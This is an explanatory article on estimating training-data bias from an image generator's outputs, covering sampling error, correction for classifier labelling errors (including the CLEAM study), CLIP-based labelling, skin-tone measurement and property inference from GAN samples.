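# Auditing training-data bias by measuring what an image generator produces

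## What a generator's outputs might reveal about its training data

An image generator is a machine-learning model that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. The contents of that collection affect what the model produces. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021), Zhou, Chen and colleagues trained a generator on 256 photographs of white women, and almost every face it produced looked like a white woman's. Auditors can therefore generate many images, count how many have some attribute, and infer how common the attribute was in training data that they may never have seen. An attribute here is any property that a person or a program can assign to an image, such as eyeglasses, perceived gender or skin tone.

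Suppose an auditor generates 1,000 faces and human annotators label 690 of them white. The auditor concludes that about 69% of the training images showed white people, and that the dataset is biased. That conclusion takes three steps, each based on different evidence.

### From a count to a judgment of bias

The 69% is a measured share, the proportion of one batch of images that received a given label. The auditor first has to use it to estimate the output share, the true proportion among all the images the model would generate under the same settings. With 1,000 images, chance alone leaves a margin of about 2.9 percentage points either way. Annotators or an attribute classifier (a model that labels images automatically) can also put faces in the wrong category, and auditors can partly correct for this if they know how often it happens.

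The auditor then uses the proportion of outputs with the attribute (the output share) to infer the proportion of training images with it (the training share). This inference fails if the generator produces a kind of image more or less often than it appeared in the training set, or if the auditor's settings skew the outputs. The difference between the output share and the training share is called the bias shift. A bias shift that makes an existing imbalance larger is called bias amplification.

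Finally, to call the dataset biased, the auditor needs a reference share to compare the training share with. If 69% of the people in the training data are white, that share is too high compared with equal shares for three racial categories but too low compared with a population that is 80% white, so two auditors with the same data can reach opposite conclusions.

The three gaps add up:

measured share − reference share = (measured share − output share) + (output share − training share) + (training share − reference share)

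In an invented example, the measured share is 69%, the output share is 66%, the training share is 60% and the reference share is 50%. The measured share exceeds the reference share by 19 points, of which labelling error and chance account for 3, the generator for 6 and the dataset for 10. An auditor who skips the intermediate steps attributes all 19 points to the dataset. The gaps can also have opposite signs and cancel out, which makes a skewed dataset look balanced.

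In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) define bias as the difference between an observed proportion and an ideal one. They calculate the bias shift by subtracting the bias of the data from the bias of the outputs. The ideal proportion cancels out, so researchers can measure the shift without first agreeing on what a fair dataset would look like.

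The 69% in the example comes from FFHQ, a widely used collection of face photographs. For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) asked paid annotators to label a random 1,000 of these photographs. The annotators labelled 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither. Because the researchers had the training photographs, they could compare them directly with generated faces, and the proportions of Black and white labels were statistically close. However, when the annotators labelled another 1,000 photographs, from a dataset with published race labels, they agreed with those labels only 76% of the time. All such figures describe race as viewers perceive it in a picture.

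### How a generator turns random numbers into images

Most of the generators in this literature are generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models. Both turn a vector of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The latent code normally comes from a distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian, which draws each number separately from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each new latent code gives a new image, so the images from a batch of random draws are a random sample of what the model produces.

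*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator maps a latent code to an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better tell real images from generated ones and updating the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

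If the generator produces too few faces with eyeglasses, the discriminator can treat eyeglasses as evidence that an image is real until the generator produces more of them. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data is the probability density of the image under the data distribution and p_g is its density under the generator. Substituting this into the training objective gives a constant plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, so every attribute has the same share in its outputs as in the data.

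The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training adjusts the parameters of a finite network, and they warned that a generator can collapse many latent codes into the same image and lose diversity. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, listed difficulty capturing the full data distribution as a known weakness of GANs.

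A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the computer adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to a real image, and a network predicts that noise; the squared error of the prediction is the loss. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the estimated noise each time until a clean image remains. The starting noise serves as the latent code, although some samplers add fresh noise along the way, so the same starting noise can lead to different images. In the latent diffusion models of Rombach and colleagues, "latent" instead refers to a compressed version of the image. These models denoise the compressed version, and a decoder then expands it into pixels.

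*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) classes diffusion models among those that maximise an approximation to the likelihood of the training data. Maximising the likelihood itself is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which brings the model's distribution closer to that of the data. This divergence is the average of log(p_data / p_model) over the data. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a kind of image that the data contain, so a model that follows this objective has to give some probability to every kind of image in the data.

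Coverage is a weaker property than correct proportions. Suppose 4% of the training images have an attribute and the model halves that to 2% while getting everything else right. The KL divergence is then 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98), or about 0.008. It would be zero for a perfect match and infinite if the model left the group out, so the objective penalises omission far more than under-representation. In practice, the link between proportions in the training data and in the outputs is even looser, because the best-looking images usually come from a reweighted version of the loss, as Rombach and colleagues note.

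Lai and colleagues define the total variation distance as the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any set of outcomes. Faces with eyeglasses are one such set, so no attribute can have a bias shift larger than the total variation distance between the training data and the outputs. An auditor cannot calculate this distance without the training data. Even if it were guaranteed to be at most 3 percentage points, a group that makes up 4% of the outputs could make up anywhere from 1% to 7% of the training data.

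### Truncation, guidance and prompts

Developers rarely show plain random draws. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, the paper that introduced the face generator StyleGAN, observe that training data represent some regions of the distribution poorly and that generators are likely to have difficulty learning them. Truncation avoids those regions by drawing a GAN's latent codes closer to their average. StyleGAN first converts the random vector of 512 numbers into a second vector, w, also of 512 numbers. If w̄ is the average of w over many draws, truncation replaces w with

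w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where ψ is a number below 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0 every latent code gives the same average face. Lower values raise image quality and reduce variety. Karras and colleagues used a form of truncation with ψ = 0.7 for the sheet of sample faces in their paper but calculated all their quality scores without it, so the pictures and the scores describe different distributions. An auditor who collects published samples inherits the same problem.

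Shrinking the noise in this way gives blurry results in a diffusion model, and guidance serves the purpose instead. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network both with a class label and, on a random fraction of examples, without it. At each denoising step the network makes a noise estimate with the label and another without, and the sampler combines them:

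guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with label − w × estimate without label

Here w is the guidance strength (unrelated to StyleGAN's vector). A positive w exaggerates whatever distinguishes images with the label from images in general. In a toy example with three classes of points in a plane, stronger guidance moved each class away from the others and concentrated it in a smaller region. Guidance improves the match to the label but reduces variety, so an audit has to report the setting. The scale differs between publications. For Ho and Salimans, w = 0 gives an ordinary model that follows the label, whereas in *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, a guidance weight of 0 means that the model ignores the label.

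Text-to-image systems take a written prompt where a simpler model takes a class label. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, a text encoder converts the prompt into a set of vectors, and the denoising network uses them through attention layers, which weight the parts of the text by their relevance to each part of the image. The model learns from pairs of images and captions, so it approximates the distribution of images given a text. If an audit finds that 69% of the pictures for "a photo of a nurse" show white people, the figure is evidence about training images with captions of that kind, and only weak evidence about the dataset as a whole.

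### The datasets that recur

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 true/false labels such as "gray hair" or "pointy nose". Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) reports that the photographs came from an earlier collection called CelebFaces. A commercial labelling company supplied the labels, and *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) documents errors in them. These errors matter because many experiments treat CelebA's labels as the true measure of how common each attribute is in the training data.

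FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) consists of 70,000 high-resolution images of faces that Karras and colleagues downloaded from the photo-sharing site Flickr, "thus inheriting all the biases of that website", in their words. They took only images under permissive licences, cropped them automatically, and paid online workers to remove statues and paintings.

FairFace has 108,501 photographs labeled for age, gender and seven racial categories. It uses public images and excludes public figures to reduce selection bias.

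LAION-5B is a collection of more than five billion image–text pairs. The non-profit organisation LAION gathered them from a public archive of web pages and used an automatic filter to keep pairs whose text appeared to match the image. The dataset is the usual point of comparison for Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model. As Zhang and colleagues point out, LAION-5B has no explicit attribute labels, so although it is open to everyone, it does not come with figures for the share of training images that have a given attribute.

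### Who would run such an audit

Security researchers use the term property inference for estimating a general property of a training set, such as its gender ratio, from the trained model. Zhou and colleagues present it as an attack, because good data are expensive to collect and a competitor could learn their composition without the owner's consent. They also propose it as a tool for fairness auditors. A regulator or civil-society group might want to know whether a company trained its model on a narrow population. Developers who build on someone else's generator also have a practical reason to learn what data it was trained on. Maluleke and colleagues urge practitioners to know the racial composition of their training data, particularly if an application needs a balanced model.

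When the training data are public and of moderate size, labelling a random sample of the images is simpler and more reliable than inferring the data's contents from the generator's outputs. Inference from outputs is useful when the owner has not disclosed the dataset. What the auditor can test then depends on their access to the generator. A closed online service may return only finished images, while a more open one also lets the auditor choose the latent codes.

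### How common, or whether this one

Membership inference tests whether a particular image was in the training set, so the auditor must already have that image. Estimating a group's share of the training data requires only samples from the model. The two results are also largely independent. An auditor who proves that a model trained on one woman's photograph learns almost nothing about the proportion of women in the data, and an accurate estimate of that proportion does not identify anyone in the data.

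Membership tests and attribute counts detect different traces of the training data. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) feed an image to a generator, feed the result back in, and repeat. Images from the training set stay close to their starting point, while unseen images drift away within a few rounds. The test depends on what the model has retained of individual examples. In their experiments with small diffusion models, a simpler single-query membership test became less accurate as the training set grew from 100 to 10,000 images. Counting attributes does not depend on such retention, because a generator that has memorised no photographs can still reproduce the proportions of its data.

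Estimates of a training set's composition can help determine whether a particular image was in it. Zhou and colleagues used their estimates of CelebA's composition to adjust the scores of an existing membership test. The test's AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

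## Counting attributes in generated images and correcting for labelling errors

To estimate what proportion of a generator's images have an attribute, an auditor first fixes the model version, the prompt or class label, the truncation or guidance value, and the number of denoising steps. Changing any of these settings can change the proportion, so others need to know them to repeat or interpret the audit. The auditor then generates n images from fresh random latent codes, discards unusable ones by a rule written down beforehand, labels the rest, and reports the proportion that have the attribute with an uncertainty interval.

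### Discarded images and sampling error

Auditors use different rules for discarding images. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, kept only images in which a program detected a face, and used the largest face where there were several. All 3,200 images met this requirement. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, let their human labellers answer "unidentifiable" and dropped the images given this label, about 3% of those from GANs and 1% of those from Stable Diffusion.

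Discarding even 3% of the images can matter. If 64.2% of the remaining faces look like women's, the share among all the images could be anywhere from 62.3% (if none of the discarded faces looked like a woman's) to 65.3% (if all of them did). For an attribute found in 2% of the remaining images, the range is 1.9% to 4.9%. An audit of a rare group therefore has to report how many images it discarded, and ideally what they looked like.

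Sampling error is easier to deal with. If the n draws are independent and the output share is p, the standard error of the measured share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. A 20% share has a margin of about 3.9 percentage points with 400 images and 0.8 points with 10,000. Cutting the margin to a fifth takes 25 times as many images.

The formula fails for very small counts. Two hits in 400 images give 0.5% plus or minus 0.7 points, a range that includes negative shares. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0 and 100%, gives 0.14% to 1.8%.

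If the attribute never appears, the auditor can still set an upper limit on its true share, p. The probability of seeing no such image in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If none of 1,000 images shows a headscarf, the true share could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This assumes the labeller recognises every headscarf. If the labeller recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%.

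### How labelling errors distort a share

Let a0 be the labeller's accuracy on images that have the attribute and a1 the accuracy on images that lack it. The positive labels come from two sources: images with the attribute that the labeller gets right, and images without it that the labeller gets wrong. On average, then,

measured share = p × a0 + (1 − p) × (1 − a1)

Suppose that 2% of the images show some group and that a classifier is right 95% of the time, whether or not an image shows the group. It correctly labels 1.9% of all images as showing the group. It also wrongly labels 5% of the other 98%, which adds 4.9%. The measured share is 6.8%, more than three times the true share, and 72% of the images labelled as showing the group do not show it. Generating more images does not correct this error. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval would run from 6.3% to 7.3%, which excludes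 the true share of 2%.

A rearrangement of the formula shows the direction of the error:

measured share = c + (a0 + a1 − 1) × (p − c), where c = (1 − a1) / (2 − a0 − a1)

The labeller's two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true share is c, and otherwise they pull the measured share towards c. When the labeller is equally accurate on both classes, c is 50%, so a skewed generator looks more balanced than it is. Teo and Cheung (2021) call this a pinching effect in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. They assembled sets of CelebA photographs of known composition and scored their imbalance with classifiers of different quality. With weaker classifiers, completely one-sided sets scored as less biased than they were. Perfectly balanced sets scored as somewhat biased, because these classifiers were more accurate on some classes than on others.

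An auditor who knows both accuracies can solve for the output share:

p = (measured share + a1 − 1) / (a0 + a1 − 1)

For the group above, this gives (0.068 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.02, the correct 2%. The estimate becomes less stable as the denominator shrinks, because dividing by it multiplies the sampling error by 1.1 at 95% accuracy on both classes and by 5 at 60%. If a0 and a1 add up to 1, the classifier gives positive labels equally often to both classes, and no calculation can recover the share.

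For rare groups, the correction becomes unreliable well before that point, because the result depends so heavily on a1. If the classifier's true accuracy on non-members is 94% and the auditor assumes 95%, the corrected figure for the 2% group is 3.1%. If the true accuracy is 96%, it is 0.9%. The correction can even produce a negative share, turning a measured 4% into −1.1%. This means either the sample was unlucky or the assumed accuracies do not fit the images.

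For more than two classes, a confusion matrix A replaces the two accuracies. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the labeller assigns label i to an image of class j. The vector of measured shares is then A multiplied by the vector of true shares, so the auditor recovers the true shares by multiplying the measured ones by the inverse of A. The inversion becomes unstable when two columns of A are nearly the same, which means the labeller assigns each label at nearly the same rate to images of both classes. The number of error rates to estimate also grows quickly with the number of classes, from two for a yes/no attribute to 42 for the seven racial categories of FairFace.

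### The CLEAM study

Teo and colleagues turned the two-class formula into a procedure called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement) and tested it on generated images that people had labelled. They generated about 9,000 faces with each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, which is built from transformer layers. Both GANs were trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution selection from CelebA. About 2,000 more faces came from Stable Diffusion. Four online workers labelled each face for perceived gender, and they also labelled the GAN faces for black hair. The researchers used the majority label. All four workers agreed on 97% of the GAN images and 99% of the Stable Diffusion images.

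The researchers treated the shares in these hand-labelled sets as the true values. For each measurement, they drew 30 random batches of 400 images, ran a classifier on them and averaged the 30 measured shares. For the GANs, they trained four classifiers with different architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 and VGG-16) and measured their accuracy on held-out photographs.

According to the hand labels, 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 faces looked like women's. ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.947 on women and 0.983 on men, and it measured 61.0%. The correction gives

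(0.610 + 0.983 − 1) / (0.947 + 0.983 − 1) = 0.593 / 0.930 = 0.638

which is 0.4 points from the truth instead of 3.2. This was the most accurate of the four classifiers. VGG-16, with accuracies of 0.801 and 0.919, measured 53.2%, so its uncorrected labels made a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced. The corrected figure was 63.6%.

Across all 16 combinations of GAN, attribute and classifier, the uncorrected figures were off by 5% to 17% of the true share, and the corrected ones by less than 2%. A classifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the uncorrected error. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both averaged 88% on black hair, but their uncorrected errors for StyleGAN2 were 6.8% and 12.0%, because ResNet-34 was less accurate on the larger class.

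The published intervals are too narrow. Only 11 of the 16 corrected 95% intervals contain the hand-labelled share, when about 15 should. (None of the uncorrected intervals does.) A likely reason is that CLEAM treats the classifier's accuracies as exactly known. If they came from 1,000 photographs of each class, the margin in the worked example would grow from 0.9 to 1.4 points. Using 30 batches of 400 images gives practically the same interval as using one sample of 12,000. The researchers drew these batches from a fixed pool of about 9,000 images, so the intervals also leave out the pool's own margin of error as a sample of the generator's output, which is roughly one point.

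To vary the true share, Teo and colleagues replaced the generator with random draws from real photographs in chosen proportions. The attribute "young" was hard to classify, with accuracies of 0.749 and 0.852 for the two classes. When the true share was 90%, the raw count gave 69% and the corrected count gave 90.5%. At a true share of 50%, raw counts sometimes did slightly better than corrected ones, because a classifier's mistakes cancel out there if its error rates on both classes are equal.

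Teo and colleagues also compared CLEAM with methods for label shift, where class proportions change between two datasets but the images within each class stay alike. With ResNet-18, black-box shift estimation, which calculates new class weights from a confusion matrix, left errors of 2.0% to 4.3%, compared with 0.3% to 1.4% for CLEAM. Retraining the classifier with those weights did not improve on raw counts. They suggest that the label-shift assumption is too strong for generated images, but CLEAM relies on nearly the same assumption because it requires the accuracy within each class to carry over from photographs to generated images. Standard black-box shift estimation solves the same equations as CLEAM and should give the same answer. The researchers instead put its class weights into their own procedure in place of the accuracies, so the gap probably reflects that adaptation more than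 the method.

Calibration adjusts a classifier's confidence scores to match how often it is right, but it can't replace CLEAM's correction for labelling errors. Temperature scaling, a common form of calibration, rescales the scores without changing which class scores highest, so the count stays the same. In one test, it left the average error at 12.4%, while CLEAM reduced it to 2.0%.

These errors cast doubt on some claims of progress. Teo and colleagues point to three earlier methods for making generators fairer, with reported relative improvements of 0.32%, 0.75% and 2.35%, all smaller than the smallest error they found in uncorrected GAN measurements. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a classifier that makes the same mistakes on two models shrinks the measured difference between them but does not create one. When Teo and colleagues remeasured one of these methods with the correction,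 its effect rose from 4.7 to 4.8 points for gender and from 1.3 to 1.8 for black hair.

For Stable Diffusion, they used CLIP, a model trained on image–caption pairs to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. Without training it further, they compared each image with the texts "A photo of a female" and "A photo of a male" and took the closer one. The prompts differed only in what followed "A photo with the face of".

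| Ending of the prompt | Women, hand labels | Women, CLIP | Women, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The correction changes the result by one or two points here, while the choice between near-synonyms in the prompt changes it by up to 36. Prompts that contained the word "person" also produced more smiling faces. An audit that reports a text-to-image model's gender balance from a single neutral prompt therefore reflects the prompt's wording as much as the model. The finding dates from 2023, but in January 2026 Balestrio saw an even larger difference between such prompts in one of two commercial systems.

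The last column is also sensitive to small changes in accuracy. With Teo and colleagues' stated accuracies for CLIP, 0.998 and 0.975, the formula corrects 20.3% to 18.3%. Their printed figure of 18.7% would require an accuracy on men of 0.980 rather than 0.975.

Finally, they applied the correction to a longer list of attributes, including beards, baldness and heavy make-up, and compared both GANs with CelebA-HQ itself. The two GANs did not differ significantly, and both were less skewed than their training data, a bias shift in the opposite direction to amplification. This result needs some caution because labelling errors also pull shares towards the middle, so a correction that was slightly too weak for generated faces would produce the same pattern.

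### Whether accuracy on photographs carries over

The correction works only if the classifier is as accurate on generated images as on the photographs used to test it. Teo and colleagues checked this on their hand-labelled generated faces. ResNet-18's accuracies for perceived gender were 0.947 and 0.983 on photographs and 0.940 and 0.984 on StyleGAN2 faces. The differences were also less than two percentage points for the other classifiers and the second GAN. Correcting with the accuracies from generated faces instead lowered the average error for gender in StyleGAN2 from 0.90% to 0.68%. CLIP's accuracy on Stable Diffusion faces was also within a percentage point of its accuracy on CelebA-HQ.

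This is good evidence for common attributes in clear portraits. It is inconclusive for rare ones, because a drift of one point in a1 can move the estimate for a 2% group to 3.1% or 0.9%. The test was also favourable, because the GANs had learned from the same collection that supplied the test photographs, and the researchers had already removed the images that people could not identify. They warn that a large mismatch between test photographs and generated images would make the correction inaccurate. Generated images of full-length figures, crowds or paintings differ from CelebA-HQ photographs much more than StyleGAN2's images do.

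An auditor can avoid the assumption by having people check a random sample of the generated images. The most economical way is to check the positive and the negative labels separately and calculate

p = measured share × q1 + (1 − measured share) × q0

where q1 is the proportion of positively labelled images that really have the attribute and q0 is the proportion of negatively labelled images that have it. For the 2% group that appeared as 6.8%, q1 is 28% and q0 is about 0.1%. No division takes place, so nothing blows up. The remaining difficulty is q0. If people check 1,000 negatively labelled images and find no member of the group, up to 0.3% of those images may still show one, which adds almost 0.3 points to the upper limit for p.

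### People, classifiers, CLIP and vision-language models as labellers

Researchers test all other labels against human ones, but the reliability of human labels depends on the attribute. Annotators in the CLEAM study were almost unanimous on gender and black hair, whereas those of Maluleke and colleagues matched published race labels only 76% of the time. Annotators can also agree and still be wrong, because they may share a stereotype. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of bias audits, describes what people notice beyond a fixed list of labels, such as posture, facial expression, signs of poverty, or who is doing what to whom in a scene, but it is impractical for people to examine 50,000 images this closely.

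A trained classifier can easily handle that many images, but it needs labelled examples of each attribute and picks up the habits of the people who labelled them. It also has to place borderline images on one side of a decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues found that measured shifts depend on the choice of classifier, particularly when many images lie close to that boundary.

CLIP can label any attribute that can be described in a phrase. It labelled gender with excellent accuracy in the CLEAM study, but it is less accurate on attributes in general. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2023), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, tested it on the CelebA attributes and found an average accuracy of 79.8%. They raised this to 81.7% by first subtracting the average image vector from each image and the average text vector from each attribute. Even these figures overstate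 how well the method would work in an audit. If an attribute appears in 20% of images, a labeller that never reports it is right 80% of the time. The researchers also ranked the images by score for each attribute and labelled the top k as positive, where k was the true number of images with the attribute. An auditor does not know k, because the purpose of the audit is to estimate it.

Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026), in *RA-ClipScore*, trace part of CLIP's weakness to its training, which scores texts against one another for each image. "Eyeglasses" and "smiling" can both be true of one face, but a higher score for one tends to lower the other. Subtracting the averages also makes the scores depend on the list of attributes. With only two attributes on the list, each score is exactly the negative of the other. To address these problems, they compare every image with a pair of texts, "This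 is a photo of" the attribute and "This is a photo without" it, and use information from separate patches of the image as well as from the whole.

On the CelebA test, with irrelevant attributes added to the list, this method was 79.75% accurate, only slightly better than plain CLIP (79.44%) and the method of Kim and colleagues (79.30%). It improved the separation between scores for images with and without an attribute more clearly. For localised attributes such as eyeglasses, the average scores of the two groups were 2.03 standard deviations apart, up from 1.47 with plain CLIP. For attributes of the whole face, the gap was 1.13, up from 0.83. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages would correctly classify about 84% of images for localised attributes and 71% for whole-face attributes. At 71% accuracy on both classes, the correction formula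 more than doubles the sampling error.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, are the most flexible option. Smith and colleagues report that audits using question answering or automatic captions have extended to disability and personality traits. Lu and colleagues say such models reason better and can explain their answers, but need much more computing power. The auditor still needs hand-checked images to estimate a0 and a1 separately for every attribute, because a fluent answer about a face can be wrong as often as a classifier's label. Many audits skip this step, whichever labeller they use. Balestrio, for instance, reports the uncorrected gender, race and age labels of DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, and treats them as consistent proxies rather than as the truth.

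### Perceived race, perceived gender and skin tone

A generated face has no real person behind it who could state a gender or ethnic background, so these labels can only describe how the face looks to a viewer. Balestrio therefore defines gender as a binary judgment about presentation. Teo and colleagues warn that labellers who rely on a few facial features will misjudge people who don't fit traditional ideas of how men and women look.

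In the correction formula, the accuracies a0 and a1 measure agreement with a particular set of labels. If an auditor takes these values from CelebA-HQ, the formula estimates the share of faces that CelebA's labellers would have called male. Labellers from another country might give a different figure, and the difference could be large for race, because racial categories differ between societies.

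Skin tone is a more physical attribute. To estimate it, Balestrio first evens out the contrast in each image and corrects its colour cast, using the brightest pixels of the background as a reference for white. A program then locates 468 points on the face and uses them to select areas of skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. Balestrio groups the selected pixels into four clusters by colour and uses the average of the largest clusters to represent the face. The last step matches this colour to the nearest tone on a published scale, using CIELAB, a colour system in which distances roughly correspond to the differences people see.

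The choice of skin-tone scale matters because the Fitzpatrick scale represents dark skin poorly. It has six types, and dermatologists developed it to describe how skin reacts to the sun, mostly in white populations. The Monk scale has ten tones and aims to cover the world's population more evenly. Balestrio used both, along with PERLA, an 11-tone scale on which higher numbers mean lighter skin, the reverse of the other two.

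The result is still a measurement of pixels, so lighting, camera and background can shift apparent skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. The white-balance step assumes that the brightest part of the background is white, which is wrong for a yellow wall or a sunset. Make-up is a less obvious source of error. Balestrio noticed that the generated women often wore blush on areas of the face that the measurement includes, while the men more often appeared in flat, cool light. Blush darkens the measured tone, so part of an apparent link between gender and skin tone may come from make-up.

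### Summary measures

With several attributes or classes, auditors usually condense the shares into one number. Some measures give the distance from equal shares. In the version that Teo and Cheung examine, the auditor subtracts the equal share from each class's share, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Shares of 90% and 10% give √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. The maximum is 0.71 for two classes and 0.87 for four, so scores for different numbers of classes are comparable only after the auditor divides each by its maximum, which turns 0.57 into 0.80.

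Teo and Cheung also tested which measure is least affected by classifier errors. With two classes, all the measures did equally well. With 16 classes, the sum of absolute differences had an average error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the version that squares the differences. The Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other, gave the same results as the sum of absolute differences.

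None of these scores shows the direction of the imbalance, so 70% women and 70% men get the same value. Chance also biases the scores upwards, because random deviations in either direction count as imbalance. In a sample of 400, a balanced two-class generator scores about 0.03 on average before normalisation. A small positive score is therefore not evidence of bias, and an audit should report the shares alongside it.

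The second kind of measure uses the training data as the reference. For a single yes/no attribute, this is the bias shift. Kim and colleagues proposed a version without yes/no labels. They calculate a CLIP-based score for the strength of an attribute in every training and generated image, estimate the distribution of scores in each set, and take the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The single-attribute divergence is the average over all attributes, typically 20. Borderline cases cause less trouble because no image has to be labelled yes or no. The divergence has no sign, so they also report the difference between the average scores, which indicates whether the generator produces too much or too little of the attribute.

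To test the measure, they mixed images edited to show make-up or bangs into a set of 30,000 FFHQ photographs. The divergence rose steadily with the number of edited images, while established quality scores did not change. People were not much better than those scores at detecting moderate shifts, so looking through samples is evidently no replacement for counting. When 40 participants compared a set in which half the faces were smiling with other sets, they responded strongly only when the share of smiles fell below about 30% or rose above 80%.

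A generator can match its training data on each attribute separately and still combine attributes wrongly. Kim and colleagues found a GAN that produced babies with beards despite competitive scores on the usual measures. Their paired-attribute divergence compares the joint distribution of two attribute scores. They tested it on three sets of 10,000 CelebA photographs with identical numbers of men, women and people with eyeglasses. In sets A and B only men wore eyeglasses, and in set C only women did. The single-attribute divergence did not detect this reversal, since it was 1.52 between A and B and 1.51 between A and C. The paired divergence for men and eyeglasses was 5.68 between A and B and 251.34 between A and C.

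Lu and colleagues ran a similar test with their revised scores, and the single-attribute divergence for eyeglasses rose from 4.5 to 694. They interpret this as greater sensitivity. But if the sets contained equal numbers of eyeglasses, as those of Kim and colleagues did, a measure of one attribute should not have changed, and the rise would mean that the eyeglasses score also depends on the wearer's gender.

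The two groups also calculate the divergence in opposite directions and estimate the distributions differently, so their numbers are not comparable even though the names are the same. One group reports 0.00000075 for StyleGAN2 and the other reports 0.00225. Their rankings agree better, with both placing StyleGAN2 ahead of StyleGAN3 and StyleGAN3 ahead of a latent diffusion model. Stable values require more than 50,000 images, according to Kim and colleagues, far more than a simple count needs. Both methods need the training images, so neither works when the dataset is secret. Both groups also acknowledge that a generator scores better under these methods if it copies whatever biases the training data contain.

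None of these measures determines how much deviation is acceptable. Smith and colleagues found that audits compare outputs either with equal shares or with outside statistics, such as a country's workforce figures, and that most report the difference without setting a limit beyond which a model fails. One study in their survey, by Naik and Nushi (2023), checked 43 occupations and found only eight within 5% of US workforce figures.

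A limit of this kind also determines how many images an audit needs. Suppose a model passes if its output share is within five points of the target, and its true share is three points away. To show that it passes, the auditor needs a margin of error below two points, which takes about 2,400 images for shares near 50%. An uncorrected labelling error of 3.2 points, like the one ResNet-18 made on StyleGAN2's faces, would be enough to make the model fail.

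## Estimating a training-set proportion from random or chosen latent codes

Correcting for labelling errors gives an auditor a good estimate of the output share. To test whether that estimate is also close to the training share, researchers need generators whose training data they know. Zhou and colleagues trained GANs on datasets whose proportions they had set, then tried to recover those proportions from the outputs.

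Zhou and colleagues considered two levels of access. In what they call the full black-box setting, the auditor receives only random samples. In the partial black-box setting, the auditor chooses the latent codes and receives the image that each one produces. The auditor doesn't see the model's parameters in either setting. For the second setting, they also assume that the auditor knows the GAN's architecture and training algorithm and has other data from the same source as the GAN's training set.

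### Random latent codes

The experiments covered five tasks: gender in CelebA, gender and age in AFAD (a collection of Asian faces labelled by age), handwritten zeros and ones, and income in US census records. For each task, Zhou and colleagues trained 40 target models, eight at each of five training-set proportions (30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%). They trained each CelebA model on 40,000 photographs and each AFAD model on 10,800, and used separate data to train the attribute classifiers.

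For each target model, the estimate of the training share was the share measured in 20,000 samples generated from random latent codes, without correcting for labelling errors. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for gender in CelebA, 2.9 for income and 9.7 for age.

In *SoK*, a review of privacy attacks on machine learning, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) recommend comparing an attack with what the attacker could achieve from prior knowledge alone. In these experiments, someone who answered "50%" for every model without looking at any images would be wrong by 12 points on average. Counting removes 80% of that error for gender but only 19% for age.

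The age classifier had to separate people aged 18 to 20 from people aged 30 to 39, and it was right only about 80% of the time, compared with more than 95% for the gender classifiers. If the age classifier were 80% accurate on both groups, it would turn a true share of 30% into 38% and a true share of 70% into 62%. The average error over the five training shares would be 4.8 points, about half of what Zhou and colleagues found. Unequal accuracies could explain the rest. If the classifier were 70% accurate on the younger group and 90% accurate on the older one, the average error would be 10 points. The correction formula would remove most of this kind of error.

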